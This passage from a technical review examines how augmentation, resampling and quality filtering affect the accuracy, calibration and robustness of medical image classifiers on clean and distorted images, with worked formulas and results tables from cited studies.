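The effect of augmentation also depends on the network. With ViT-B, RandAugment left balanced accuracy on clean skin lesion images unchanged at 61.6% and raised it on corrupted ones from 44.4% to 49.5%. Rotation and erasing, which gave ResNet-18 its highest balanced accuracy on corrupted lesions, was the worst method for ViT-B, lowering its balanced accuracy to 35.0%. On corrupted slides, AugMix overtook RandAugment with ViT-B, reaching 77.6% accuracy against 72.7%. ViT-B was less accurate than ResNet-18 on corrupted slides with most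 methods, including the baseline, despite its clear lead in the 2024 MedMNIST-C comparison.

Doerrich and colleagues also provide evidence on whether targeted augmentation lowers clean accuracy, a question the original MedMNIST-C experiment left open. They trained another network, DenseNet-121, on all 12 MedMNIST datasets. Clean balanced accuracy averaged 79% without augmentation, 80% with the targeted method from MedMNIST-C and 81% with RandAugment. Targeted augmentation may therefore produce its large gains on corrupted images without lowering average clean accuracy, although this compares two studies with different networks and metrics. An average over 12 datasets can also hide a loss on one of them, as the skin results show.

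### Does confidence still match accuracy?

A classifier usually reports a confidence along with each diagnosis, and a clinic may send low-confidence images to a specialist. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the network is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Gong measured expected calibration error, which sorts images into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

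$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of images in band *m* and *N* is the total number of images. Suppose 60 images have an average confidence of 95% but the network is right on only 80% of them, while another 40 have an average confidence of 60% and the network is right on 60%. The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

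On corrupted slides, the baseline ResNet-18 was 59.8% accurate, with a calibration error of 35 percentage points. If all of the calibration error came from overconfidence, the network's average confidence was about 95%. A clinic that relied on low confidence to catch bad images would have missed most of the slides the network misclassified. RandAugment cut the calibration error to 7 points.

A well-calibrated network can still classify poorly, however. Of the ResNet-18 methods, CutMix had the lowest calibration error on skin lesions (4.8 points on clean images and 7.1 on corrupted ones) but also the lowest balanced accuracy. Because 66.9% of the test lesions are moles, a program that called every lesion a mole with 66.9% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. CutMix wasn't always well calibrated, either. With ViT-B on corrupted slides, its calibration error was 44 points, the highest in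 the thesis.

### How many training images to alter

The dose of augmentation also affects its clean cost. In 2024, researchers trained ten small convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, using the PneumoniaMNIST dataset at 28 × 28 pixels. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the 4,708 training images with altered versions, using one kind of alteration at a time. Because they replaced images instead of adding more, the training set stayed the same size. These are the average error rates on clean test images:

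| Share altered | Noise | Contrast | Rotation | Tilt | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 13.4% | 12.4% | 15.4% | 15.1% | 14.2% |
| 40% | 15.1% | 16.6% | 13.8% | 15.8% | 12.9% |
| 60% | 15.2% | 16.2% | 15.7% | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| 100% | 12.5% | 30.1% | 15.4% | 18.1% | 16.5% |

The researchers concluded that altering even most of the training images did not significantly reduce clean accuracy. The table supports this for up to 60% of images, but altering the contrast of every image doubled the error rate on clean images. Almost all the extra errors were false alarms. The precision and recall figures imply that the networks wrongly flagged about 40% of healthy children after standard training and about 80% after training only on altered contrast. The networks trained only on altered contrast misclassified only 14.7% of test images with the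 same contrast change, so they had learned the task, but only for altered images.

Augmenting a small share of the training images provided most of the protection. With every test image blurred, the error rate was 33.5% after standard training and 14.0% after training with blur on either 20% or 100% of the images. The noise and blur were mild, at or near the weakest levels in the standard photograph benchmark, and the test set had only 624 images. Training for stronger distortions might require augmenting a larger share of the images and might reduce clean accuracy more.

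Doerrich and colleagues varied the dose in finer steps. Their method, Colorist, gives one training image the overall colours of another, chosen at random. For each colour channel, it changes a pixel of brightness *x* to

$$x' = (x - \mu_c)\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_c} + \mu_s,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel in the original image, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are those of the image that supplies the colours. If a pixel has a red value of 0.70 in a slide with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the second slide has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the new value is 0.55. Edges and shapes stay where they were. The only detail lost is in pixels that the formula pushes beyond pure black or full brightness, about 2% of them in a test on pathology slides.

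They raised the probability of altering an image from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, training a DenseNet-121 three times at each step. They tested the networks on the 12 MedMNIST datasets and on seven others in which the test images differed from the training images in, for example, hospital, stain, microscope or skin tone. These are average balanced accuracies:

| Probability of altering an image | MedMNIST | Shifted datasets |
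|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% | 39.5% |
| 30% | 79.5% | 54.4% |
| 100% | 75.8% | 53.6% |

Both averages were highest at an augmentation probability of 30%. Higher probabilities did not improve performance further on the shifted datasets, and clean performance fell, ending 2.9 points below the score without augmentation. The best probability may not be exactly 30%. A probability of 10% gave 79.2% on MedMNIST, which differs from the 30% result by well under the variation between runs, and the researchers compared probabilities on the test images, which tends to overstate the best score.

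A plausible cause of the drop at 100% is that Colorist can take colours from an image with a different diagnosis. When Colorist alters every image, overall colour and brightness no longer carry information about the label, so the network learns to ignore them. At 30%, most images keep their own colours and the network can still use them.

Preserving clean accuracy doesn't always require a low share of altered images, though. RandAugment, with two operations drawn from a list of 14, leaves only about 1 in 200 images completely unaltered, but it didn't reduce clean accuracy on pathology slides. The variety of its operations may explain this. For example, most images that it rotates or shifts still have normal contrast, whereas one network in the pneumonia experiment was trained only on images with altered contrast.

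### When augmentation removes the evidence

The dose matters less if an alteration destroys what the diagnosis depends on. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ABO-Med*, compared augmentation methods for few-shot learning, in which a network must learn new classes from a handful of examples. Their baseline used crops, flips and colour changes. They compared it with CutMix, MixUp, Cutout (which masks a square of the image) and MedRAug, their own method, which chooses operations to suit each image type. With ten examples per class, accuracy on undistorted images was:

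| Images | Baseline | CutMix | MixUp | Cutout | MedRAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cells | 87.6% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 82.6% | 90.5% |
| Skin lesions | 63.7% | 56.0% | 53.8% | 57.3% | 67.0% |
| Breast tissue | 76.2% | 74.2% | 73.7% | 73.2% | 80.2% |

Mixing and masking lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 10 points on cervical cells and skin lesions. Shi and colleagues suggest that these methods disrupt important visual patterns. For example, a mask over the centre of a small lesion could hide everything that identifies it. On breast tissue the drop was only 2 to 3 points, and with fewer examples per class the same methods sometimes beat the baseline. Tissue patterns often repeat across a slide, so the network may still find them outside a masked patch.

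MedRAug did best on all three datasets. For cervical cells, it uses rotation, scaling and mild changes in brightness, contrast and colour, but preserves the cell's shape. For breast tissue, it also varies the strength of the two standard stains, which differs between laboratories. Shi and colleagues didn't test distorted images, so the experiment measures clean performance but not robustness. Few-shot networks also train differently from ordinary classifiers, so mixing may affect ordinary classifiers less.

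Colour can help a network classify medical images, but it can also mislead it. When Doerrich and colleagues used conversion to greyscale as augmentation, average balanced accuracy on MedMNIST fell from 79% to 65%. Eight of the 12 datasets are already greyscale. If their scores didn't change, the four colour datasets lost about 42 points on average. Part of that loss may have come from testing on colour images that differed from the training images. But on breast cancer slides from a new hospital, greyscale training raised balanced accuracy from 63% to 74%, probably because colour differences between hospitals had been misleading the network.

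Texture raises the same problem. StyleAug teaches a network to rely on shape rather than texture, which suits photographs of cars and animals. On CIFAR-10, it gave Gong's ResNet-18 the best accuracy on corrupted photographs, 78.2% against 71.3% for the baseline, without lowering clean accuracy. On pathology slides, where tissue types differ largely in texture, it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, more than any other method. Texture can't fully explain this drop, because with ViT-B, StyleAug gave the highest clean accuracy on slides, 95.2%.

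Even a flip can remove evidence that a classifier needs. If a label distinguishes left organs from right ones, a mirrored scan of a left kidney looks like a right kidney but keeps the wrong label. Doerrich and colleagues found that random flips lowered the MedMNIST average from 79% to 76%, but they didn't investigate why. Before choosing an alteration, a developer can ask whether two patients with different diagnoses might differ only in the property it changes. If so, the alteration should stay within the range seen among patients with the same diagnosis.

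### Noise in only part of the image

An early attempt to avoid the trade-off altered only part of each image, rather than altering fewer images. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, built on two existing methods. On CIFAR-10, Cutout raised clean accuracy but didn't make the network more robust, while adding Gaussian noise to the whole image improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. Patch Gaussian adds noise only inside a randomly placed square, so the network must classify images despite the noise but can still use fine detail outside the square.

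In these results, the corruption error is relative to a network trained with only flips and crops (for ImageNet, a ResNet-50), so lower is better:

| Photographs and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | flips and crops | 96.2% | 1.00 |
| | noise everywhere | 94.1% | 0.89 |
| | noise in a patch | 96.6% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | flips and crops | 76.4% | 1.00 |
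| | noise everywhere | 75.6% | 0.90 |
| | noise in a patch | 76.0% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-200 | flips and crops | 78.6% | 0.88 |
| | noise everywhere | 78.7% | 0.80 |
| | noise in a patch | 78.7% | 0.74 |

On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian improved both clean accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet, it lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.4 points, half the drop caused by adding noise to the whole image. The much larger ResNet-200 lost no clean accuracy with either method, which fits the idea that limited capacity causes some of the trade-off. But stronger noise over the whole image lowered ResNet-200's clean accuracy below its baseline, to 78.1%.

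On ImageNet, the method mainly improved robustness to noise. When the noise corruptions were excluded, ResNet-50's relative error fell only to 0.97. Lopes and colleagues chose the patch size and noise strength that gave the most robust network above a minimum accuracy on the clean test images, so the clean scores may be slightly optimistic. The best patches covered most of the picture, so in medical images strong noise could hide a small lesion, just as Cutout does.

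### When is the cost worth paying?

As with adversarial training, whether a defence pays depends on the share of images that are distorted. Suppose a defence loses *c* points of accuracy on clean images and gains *g* points on distorted ones, and a share *p* of the clinic's images is distorted. The overall change in accuracy is

$$gp - c(1-p),$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

If augmentation lowers accuracy on clean images by 1 point and raises it on distorted images by 9, it improves overall accuracy when more than 10% of images are distorted. In a clinic where 20% are distorted, overall accuracy rises by 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 point. Where 5% are distorted, it falls by half a point.

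These are the break-even shares for some of Gong's ResNet-18 results, calculated from the unrounded scores:

| Method and images | Measure | Clean cost | Gain on corrupted images | Pays when distorted images exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment, slides | accuracy | 4.9 | 23.6 | 17% |
| AugMix, slides | accuracy | 6.5 | 18.7 | 26% |
| StyleAug, slides | accuracy | 11.0 | 15.8 | 41% |
| RandAugment, skin | accuracy | 0.4 | 2.1 | 18% |
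| Rotation and erasing, skin | balanced accuracy | 0.4 | 2.8 | 14% |
| AugMix, skin | balanced accuracy | 7.6 | 1.7 | 82% |

The table omits RandAugment on slides because it improved scores on both clean and distorted images, so it helps whatever share of images is distorted. On skin lesions, RandAugment improves overall accuracy only when more than 18% of images are distorted. It doesn't improve overall balanced accuracy at any share, because it lowered balanced accuracy on both clean and distorted images.

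A benchmark average may overstate *g* for a clinic where most images are only slightly blurred. Small losses in clean accuracy are also hard to measure. If *g* is 9 and *c* could be anywhere from 0 to 2, the break-even share could be from 0% to 18%.

The rule also treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the 1-point loss on clean images consists entirely of missed cancers and the 9-point gain on distorted images entirely of avoided false alarms, the weighted loss is 10 and the weighted gain is 9, so the defence reduces total harm only when more than about 53% of images are distorted. If it instead causes false alarms on clean images and prevents missed cancers on distorted ones, the weighted loss is 1 and the weighted gain is 90, and the break-even share is about 1%. To decide whether to use the defence, a developer therefore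 needs separate counts of missed disease and false alarms on both clean and distorted images.

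## Can resampling the training images protect against distortions?

Resampling changes only how often a classifier trains on each image, so it can help with distortions that already occur in the training images but can't add new ones. Most evidence for resampling comes from work on rare diagnoses and small patient groups. Few researchers have tested classifiers trained this way on blurred or noisy images.

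### How developers set the weights

To resample, a developer gives each training image *i* a weight $w_i$. The training program then draws the image with probability

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Standard training uses equal weights. The main alternatives base the weights on class, patient group, difficulty or image quality:

| Basis | Weight | Images drawn more often |
|---|---|---|
| Class | $N/(C\,N_c)$ | rare diagnoses |
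| Patient group | $N/(G\,N_g)$ | small groups, such as older patients with a fracture |
| Difficulty | $e^{\beta L_i}$ | images on which the network makes large errors |
| Image quality | a score for blur, noise or artefacts | damaged images or good ones, as the developer chooses |

Here *N* is the number of training images, *C* and *G* are the numbers of classes and groups, and $N_c$ and $N_g$ are the numbers of images in the image's own class and group. $L_i$ is the network's latest loss on the image, and *β* controls how strongly the program favours difficult images.

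Bharadwaj, Shedsale and colleagues (2026) used class weights in *Robust Lightweight Deep Learning Models for Oral Cancer Screening*. Of their 17,744 training photographs of mouths, 2,932 showed suspicious lesions. The weighting formula gives each suspicious image a weight of 17,744/(2 × 2,932), or 3.03, and each of the others a weight of 0.60.

Weighting training images by quality requires a measure of how damaged each one is. In *Attenuation artifact detection and severity classification in intracoronary OCT*, Cancian, Saitta and colleagues (2025) used scans from inside the coronary arteries, where leftover blood and gas bubbles cast shadows. They sorted the images into levels by the amount of shadow. Each image's weight was the size of the most common level divided by the size of its own level, capped at 50 to avoid overfitting. For example, if the most common level was "no shadow" with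 2,500 images and the rarest level had 25, images in the rarest level would have a weight of 50 instead of 100. Their network detects artefacts, not disease, and the team didn't train a version without the weights, so the study doesn't show whether the weights helped.

Developers can apply weights in three ways, which *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) calls subsetting, upsampling and upweighting. Subsetting leaves out images from the larger classes until all classes are the same size. Upsampling keeps every image but draws those from the smaller classes more often. Upweighting (or reweighting) draws images as usual but multiplies the loss on those from the smaller classes. Upsampling and upweighting have the same effect on average, though training can go differently with each.

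These methods can only reweight images already in the training set. Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020) note this limit of their own approach in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*. If no training scan has motion blur, reweighting can't add it, whereas augmentation can create it from any sharp scan. Resampling does have the advantage of using real distortions. A scan from a failing detector may be dim, noisy and slightly blurred in a combination that a simulation would miss.

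### Drawing 200 blurred images more often

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, of which 200 are blurred. With standard training, 2% of the images the network sees are blurred. To raise that share to *s*, each blurred image needs a weight of

$$w = \frac{s\,n_{clean}}{(1-s)\,n_{blurred}},$$

if clean images keep a weight of 1. For a share of 20%, this is (0.2 × 9,800)/(0.8 × 200), or 12.25. In an epoch of 10,000 draws, about 2,000 will then be of blurred images, which is about 10 draws for each one.

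Unequal weights make the training set behave like a smaller one. A common measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{12{,}250^2}{200 \times 12.25^2 + 9{,}800 \times 1^2} \approx 3{,}770.$$

If losses vary by similar amounts on blurred and clean images, an average over the weighted images is therefore about as precise as an average over 3,770 equally weighted ones. This measure overstates the damage in one respect, because the network can still learn from all 10,000 images.

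How many clean images the network sees depends on the length of training. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give a formula for this. If a program makes *k* random draws from *M* images and can draw the same image again, the expected number of different images is

$$M\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^k\right).$$

These are the results for several target shares:

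| Share of draws that are blurred | Weight of a blurred image | Draws of each blurred image per epoch | Different clean images seen in one epoch | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (standard training) | 1 | 1 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 2.5 | about 6,080 | about 9,560 |
| 20% | 12.25 | 10 | about 5,470 | about 3,770 |
| 50% | 49 | 25 | about 3,920 | 784 |

At a share of 20%, the network skips more than 4,000 clean images in the first epoch, but after five epochs it will have trained on about 98% of all clean images. It still trains on clean images 18% less often than it would with standard training, so it may learn less about fine details that show up only in sharp images, unless the developer trains it for longer.

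Longer training increases the risk of memorisation. Over 20 epochs, the network would train on each blurred image about 200 times and each clean one about 16 times. It could learn the right answers for those 200 blurred images from incidental details, such as the shape of a particular patient's ribs, and still do badly on new blurred images. If only 20 of the blurred images show disease, the network can learn how disease looks under blur only from those 20, however often the program draws them.

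Augmentation carries less of this risk. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that, in general image classification, blurring 10% to 20% of the training images raised accuracy on strongly blurred test images from about 20% to over 80%. Resampling until 20% of the training images are blurred would probably help less, because it repeats the same 200 blurred images, whereas blurring a new random fifth of 10,000 images in each epoch gives 2,000 different ones.

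### Balancing classes and patient groups

The best evidence on resampling comes from measuring failures on particular groups, not on corrupted images. Researchers usually define a group by combining a class with another attribute. For example, one collection of celebrity photographs contains 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men. A network trained to recognise blond hair can do well on average by relying partly on signs that the person is a woman, but it will then make more mistakes on blond men. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst, reveals this problem.

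Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ways of balancing the data on two collections of photographs and two of text. These are the average worst-group accuracies:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 73.5% |
| Classes balanced by leaving images or texts out | 69.6% |
| Classes balanced by drawing rare ones more often | 76.2% |
| Groups balanced by drawing rare ones more often | 78.4% |
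| Groups balanced by leaving images or texts out | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% |

Group DRO, a more complicated method, keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss during training. Its lead came mostly from one of the text datasets, and simple group balancing did about as well on the two photo datasets.

Balancing the classes by leaving examples out did worse than standard training. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random removal can discard most of a small group. The same could happen to distorted images. Suppose the 10,000 images in the earlier example are 9,000 benign and 1,000 malignant, and 2% of each are blurred. Randomly keeping 1,000 benign images would balance the classes, but it would reduce the blurred benign images from 180 to about 20. The training set would then have about 40 blurred images instead of 200.

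Drawing rare groups more often relies more on early stopping and strong weight decay, two common protections against memorisation. When the researchers removed both, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with this method but by only 1.5 points when they balanced groups by leaving examples out. When they chose the final network by its average accuracy on validation data instead of its worst-group accuracy, every method lost at least 10 points of worst-group accuracy. By analogy, a developer who resamples to protect against blur should check the results on a separate set of blurred images, because the version with the highest average accuracy may not be the one that handles blur best.

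Simple balancing also did well against other methods on chest X-rays. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods on two large public collections, grouping patients by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. Their balanced training drew images from small groups more often, so that all groups were equally common. They present their results for recognising X-rays with no abnormality as typical. In those results, no other method significantly beat balanced training on the worst-case group by any measure. Balanced training beat standard training only in some cases, mainly in AUC. Methods designed to equalise error rates between groups did so by making performance worse for every group.

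A program extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports. Zhang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which its "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 54.3% (100% would mean no errors) on one of the collections. Resampling can make such mistakes more harmful, because a mislabelled X-ray with a weight of 12.25 has 12.25 times its normal influence on training.

Hill and colleagues studied last-layer retraining, which takes less computation. A developer trains the whole network as usual, then refits only its final layer on separate data. On the same four collections, this improved worst-group accuracy mainly when the groups were better balanced in the separate data than in the original training data. Average accuracy stayed close to that of standard training, so by this measure the method did little harm to clean accuracy. Balancing classes while training the whole network also changed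 average accuracy little, except that leaving examples out lowered it. But drawing rare groups more often, or giving their loss more weight, sometimes made worst-group accuracy collapse during training, even though these methods use all the data.

These results apply to distortions most directly when image quality and diagnosis are linked. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients and the machine takes blurrier images, so that 160 of the 200 blurred images show disease. A network could learn to treat blur as a sign of disease. Resampling to get equal numbers of blurred healthy, blurred diseased, sharp healthy and sharp diseased images would remove that link, but it wouldn't teach the network to find a hairline fracture hidden by blur.

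### Why class balancing changes predicted probabilities

Class balancing makes a network report higher probabilities for rare diagnoses. Suppose an image has a true probability *p* of showing a suspicious lesion, and the network reports *q*. With weights $w_1$ for suspicious images and $w_0$ for the rest, the expected loss is

$$-w_1\,p\log q - w_0\,(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest when

$$q = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)}.$$

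With the weights of 3.03 and 0.60 from the oral cancer study, the classifier outputs a probability of 36% for an image with a true 10% chance of being suspicious. An output of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 16.5%, the share of suspicious images in the training set. If a clinic refers every patient above 50%, balancing the classes has much the same effect as lowering its cut-off to 16.5%.

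Bharadwaj and colleagues found the pattern that this predicts. Sensitivity is the share of suspicious images that a network detects, and specificity is the share of other images that it correctly clears. These are the averages over ten training runs of MobileViTv2, the network they chose for their final system:

| Training | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No class balancing | 75.5% | 90.5% | 83.0% |
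| Common class reduced | 83.6% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Rare class drawn more often | 76.2% | 90.1% | 83.2% |
| Class weights in the loss | 83.8% | 85.7% | 84.8% |

With class weights, the network would detect about 81 more suspicious images among the 5,915 test images but raise about 234 more false alarms. Plain accuracy would fall from about 88.0% to 85.4%, although balanced accuracy rises by nearly two points. As with augmentation on skin lesions, the effect on clean performance depends on the measure. A developer might get much of the gain in sensitivity by lowering the original network's cut-off, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

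A clinic that needs accurate probabilities can reverse the shift with

$$p = \frac{w_0\,q}{w_0\,q + w_1\,(1-q)}.$$

This correction is exact only if the network has learned the weighted probabilities accurately, which is unlikely if it has memorised the rare images. Drawing blurred images more often can cause a similar shift. If 5% of sharp images and 30% of blurred ones show disease, increasing the share of blurred images from 2% to 20% raises the disease rate in training from 5.5% to 10%. A network that can't recognise blur will then overestimate the risk for sharp images.

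The oral cancer study also provides a rare test of a class-weighted network on distorted images. Bharadwaj and colleagues added noise to the test photographs and measured the performance of their best MobileViTv2:

| Added noise | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 86.5% |
| Gaussian, 15% | 76.0% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian, 25% | 58.4% | 89.5% |
| Stripes, 7% | 51.7% | 88.3% |
| Impulse, 2% | 68.5% | 88.1% |
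| Impulse, 7% | 5.1% | 99.3% |

Under the strongest impulse noise, the network missed about 95% of the suspicious images. Class weights had made it more sensitive on clean photographs but did not keep it sensitive on noisy ones. The researchers didn't run the same test on an unweighted network, so the weights may still have helped a little.

### Drawing difficult images more often

Weighting images by difficulty doesn't require anyone to label groups or distortions. The method of Fidon and colleagues stores the latest loss $L_i$ for each training image and draws images with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta L_i}$. As the network improves on a difficult image, that image's loss falls and the method draws other images more often.

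The strength of the weighting matters a great deal. With *β* = 100, the program draws an image 7.4 times as often as one whose loss is 0.02 lower. With *β* = 1,000, the ratio is about 485 million, so training would use almost nothing but the few most difficult images.

The researchers tested this on brain MRI, using 268 training scans and 125 test scans. The task was tumour segmentation, not diagnosis. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 100%. The spread in the table below is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, and a smaller spread means more consistent results. Both networks used the same momentum setting, and the weighted one used *β* = 100:

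| Tumour region | Mean Dice, standard | Mean Dice, weighted | Spread, standard | Spread, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 90.7% | 90.6% | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Tumour core | 83.9% | 84.1% | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Enhancing tumour | 73.0% | 74.5% | 15.6 | 13.8 |

The weighting made results more consistent on the two harder regions without meaningfully lowering the mean score. For the enhancing tumour, the improvement came from fewer poor outlines on scans from one archive. But with *β* = 1,000, mean and median scores for every region were lower than with standard training. Fidon and colleagues didn't add distortions to the test scans, so the experiment measures consistency across ordinary scans from many hospitals, not robustness to corruptions.

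Difficulty weighting, which draws difficult images more often during training, could still favour distorted images. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), a study of skin images taken with a dermatoscope, found that low-quality images were notably more common among those that were difficult to classify. But the weighting would also favour mislabelled images and images in which blur has hidden the lesion completely, and a network can do little with these except memorise them.

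One solution is to measure blur separately. The dermatoscope study found that two standard tools, Laplacian filters and wavelets, could distinguish blurred images from sharp ones. Laplacian filters respond to abrupt changes in brightness, which blur smooths out, and wavelets split an image into details of different sizes. A developer could use either tool to find the blurred images, then ask a specialist which of them still show enough to support the diagnosis.

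### Should damaged images be removed?

There is only weak evidence that removing damaged images before training helps, though developers often do it. *AdvBlur* (2025) describes a classifier for diabetic eye disease, tested on three outside collections of retinal photographs. Removing images that an automatic check rejected barely changed its average accuracy, from 68.6% to 68.5%. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.0% on one collection and fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points on the other two. The developers credit their loss function with handling poor images automatically. They mention filtering images for testing as well as training, so the two averages may not come from the same test images.

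Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, isolated the effect of removal more carefully. They trained networks to tell lung cancer from normal tissue in small tiles cut from microscope slides. An automatic tool estimated how much of each tile was covered by artefacts such as folds, pen marks, air bubbles and out-of-focus areas. The researchers then varied how much artefact they allowed in the training tiles:

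| Artefact allowed | Candidate tiles | Accuracy on clean test tiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25,748 | 87.4% |
| Up to 1% of the tile | 31,880 | 89.2% |
| Up to 5% of the tile | 35,276 | 89.2% |
| Any amount | 45,211 | 88.0% |

Parreño Centeno and colleagues found that excluding every tile with a detected artefact removed about 43% of the candidate tiles but didn't improve accuracy. The differences in accuracy were small compared with the variation between training runs, and the test tiles came from only ten patients. Every network was trained on 18,183 tiles, with the same number from each patient and class, so the comparison doesn't include the harm that a smaller training set might cause. Because the test tiles had no detected artefacts, the result suggests that training on damaged tiles reduces accuracy on clean images little, if at all, but it doesn't show whether those tiles make a network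 more robust.

In a separate experiment on detecting cancer in lymph nodes, which used 4,000 tiles from each slide, excluding tiles with artefacts covering more than 0.1% of their area lowered AUC by 0.047. Looser limits of 10% and 20% made no clear difference. Excluding tiles that were mostly blank background raised AUC from 0.758 to 0.839. The strict artefact limit may have lowered AUC partly because blank tiles replaced slightly damaged tissue.

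Strict rules also discard images that a specialist can still use. A pathologist judged 100 image crops without knowing how much artefact each was supposed to contain, and rated 43 as usable, 45 as unusable and 12 as uncertain. A rule that allowed at most 1% artefact and required at least 50% tissue would have kept only one of the unusable crops, but also thrown out 22 of the 43 usable ones. In nearly all of those 22, artefacts covered only 5% to 10% of the area.

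Low-quality images can also add useful information when good ones are scarce. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) added low-resolution images to a smaller set of high-resolution ones. The extra images improved results even when the researchers had also blurred them or added noise, though damaged images generally helped less than undamaged ones at the same resolution.

### Should they count for less, or for more?

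A developer can keep damaged images but give them less weight in training. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this on their mouth photographs, after removing those too poor for diagnosis. They used two automatic quality scores, one based on the statistics of natural photographs and the other on a vision-language model. With either score, sensitivity fell by 4 to 9 points in four of the six networks. It rose in the other two, but their specificity fell.

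The researchers suggest that general quality scores are a poor guide to diagnostic value. A slightly noisy photograph can still show a lesion clearly, and a sharp, well-lit one may show nothing useful. Health workers took the photographs with many kinds of phone, so noise was common, and the scores may have reduced the weight of many good training examples.

Van, Carey and Wu (2024), in *Robust Influence-based Training Methods for Noisy Brain MRI*, gave more weight to troublesome images instead. They classified three types of brain tumour and added noise to every training scan, but kept a small set of clean scans for validation. For each training scan, they estimated its influence, which is how much the loss on the validation scans would change if the training scan had slightly more weight. Harmful scans, which would increase the loss, received weights close to 2, while helpful scans received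 weights close to 1.

This choice is surprising, because by the method's own estimate, giving more weight to harmful scans should increase the validation loss. The researchers reasoned that the network would learn more from the scans it handled badly. The table shows the average accuracy over five training runs. It includes a second method, which used the same influence estimates to alter the pixels of the most influential tenth of the training scans:

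| Noise type | Test scans | Standard training | Reweighted scans | Altered scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | all clean | 87.8% | 88.8% | 89.5% |
| Gaussian | half noisy | 88.9% | 89.2% | 90.7% |
| Rician | all clean | 86.5% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Rician | half noisy | 88.4% | 89.5% | 90.5% |

In an experiment with Rician noise, which occurs in MRI, reweighting improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.8 to 3.4 points, so chance could explain the gains. Altering the scans did better than reweighting in all four comparisons. Because every training scan was noisy, the experiment didn't test the more common case, where a few damaged images are mixed with many good ones.

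### Adding real artefacts to clean images

Damaged images may be more useful as a source of artefacts for augmentation. Parreño Centeno and colleagues worked on another task, outlining tumour and the supporting tissue around it. They cut real artefacts out of some slides and pasted them onto half of the training tiles, keeping the correct outlines the same. The pasted artefacts covered roughly 5% to 35% of a tile.

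They compared this with two controls. One covered areas of the same shape and size with plain colour and faint noise, and the other pasted in clean tissue. For the test, they pasted artefacts from different slides over about 30% of each tile. These are the average Dice scores over three training runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Clean tiles | Tiles with severe artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| No added artefacts | 0.914 | 0.836 |
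| Pasted clean tissue | – | 0.844 |
| Covered areas | – | 0.852 |
| Pasted real artefacts | 0.914 | 0.896 |

Severe artefacts lowered the score by 0.078 without the augmentation and by 0.019 with it, with no measurable loss on clean images. The controls brought much smaller gains, so the appearance of real artefacts seems to matter more than hiding part of the tile. The same pasting method produced both the training and test images, which probably made the test easier than naturally damaged slides would be. Still, pasting can put a single fold or pen mark on thousands of different tiles, whereas resampling can only repeat the tile where it was found.

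## What is gained and lost when defences are combined?

The benefits of two defences may add up, or they may overlap because both correct the same errors. One defence may also interfere with the other. Telling these apart takes four networks: one with standard training, one with each defence alone and one with both. If *a* is accuracy, the interaction is

$$I = a_{both} - a_1 - a_2 + a_{none}.$$

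Suppose accuracy on blurred images is 60% with standard training, 70% with augmentation and 65% with resampling. If the combination reaches 75%, the gains add up and *I* is 0. At 72%, the gains partly overlap and *I* is −3. At 68%, adding resampling has made the augmented network less accurate.

### Oversampling at three levels of augmentation

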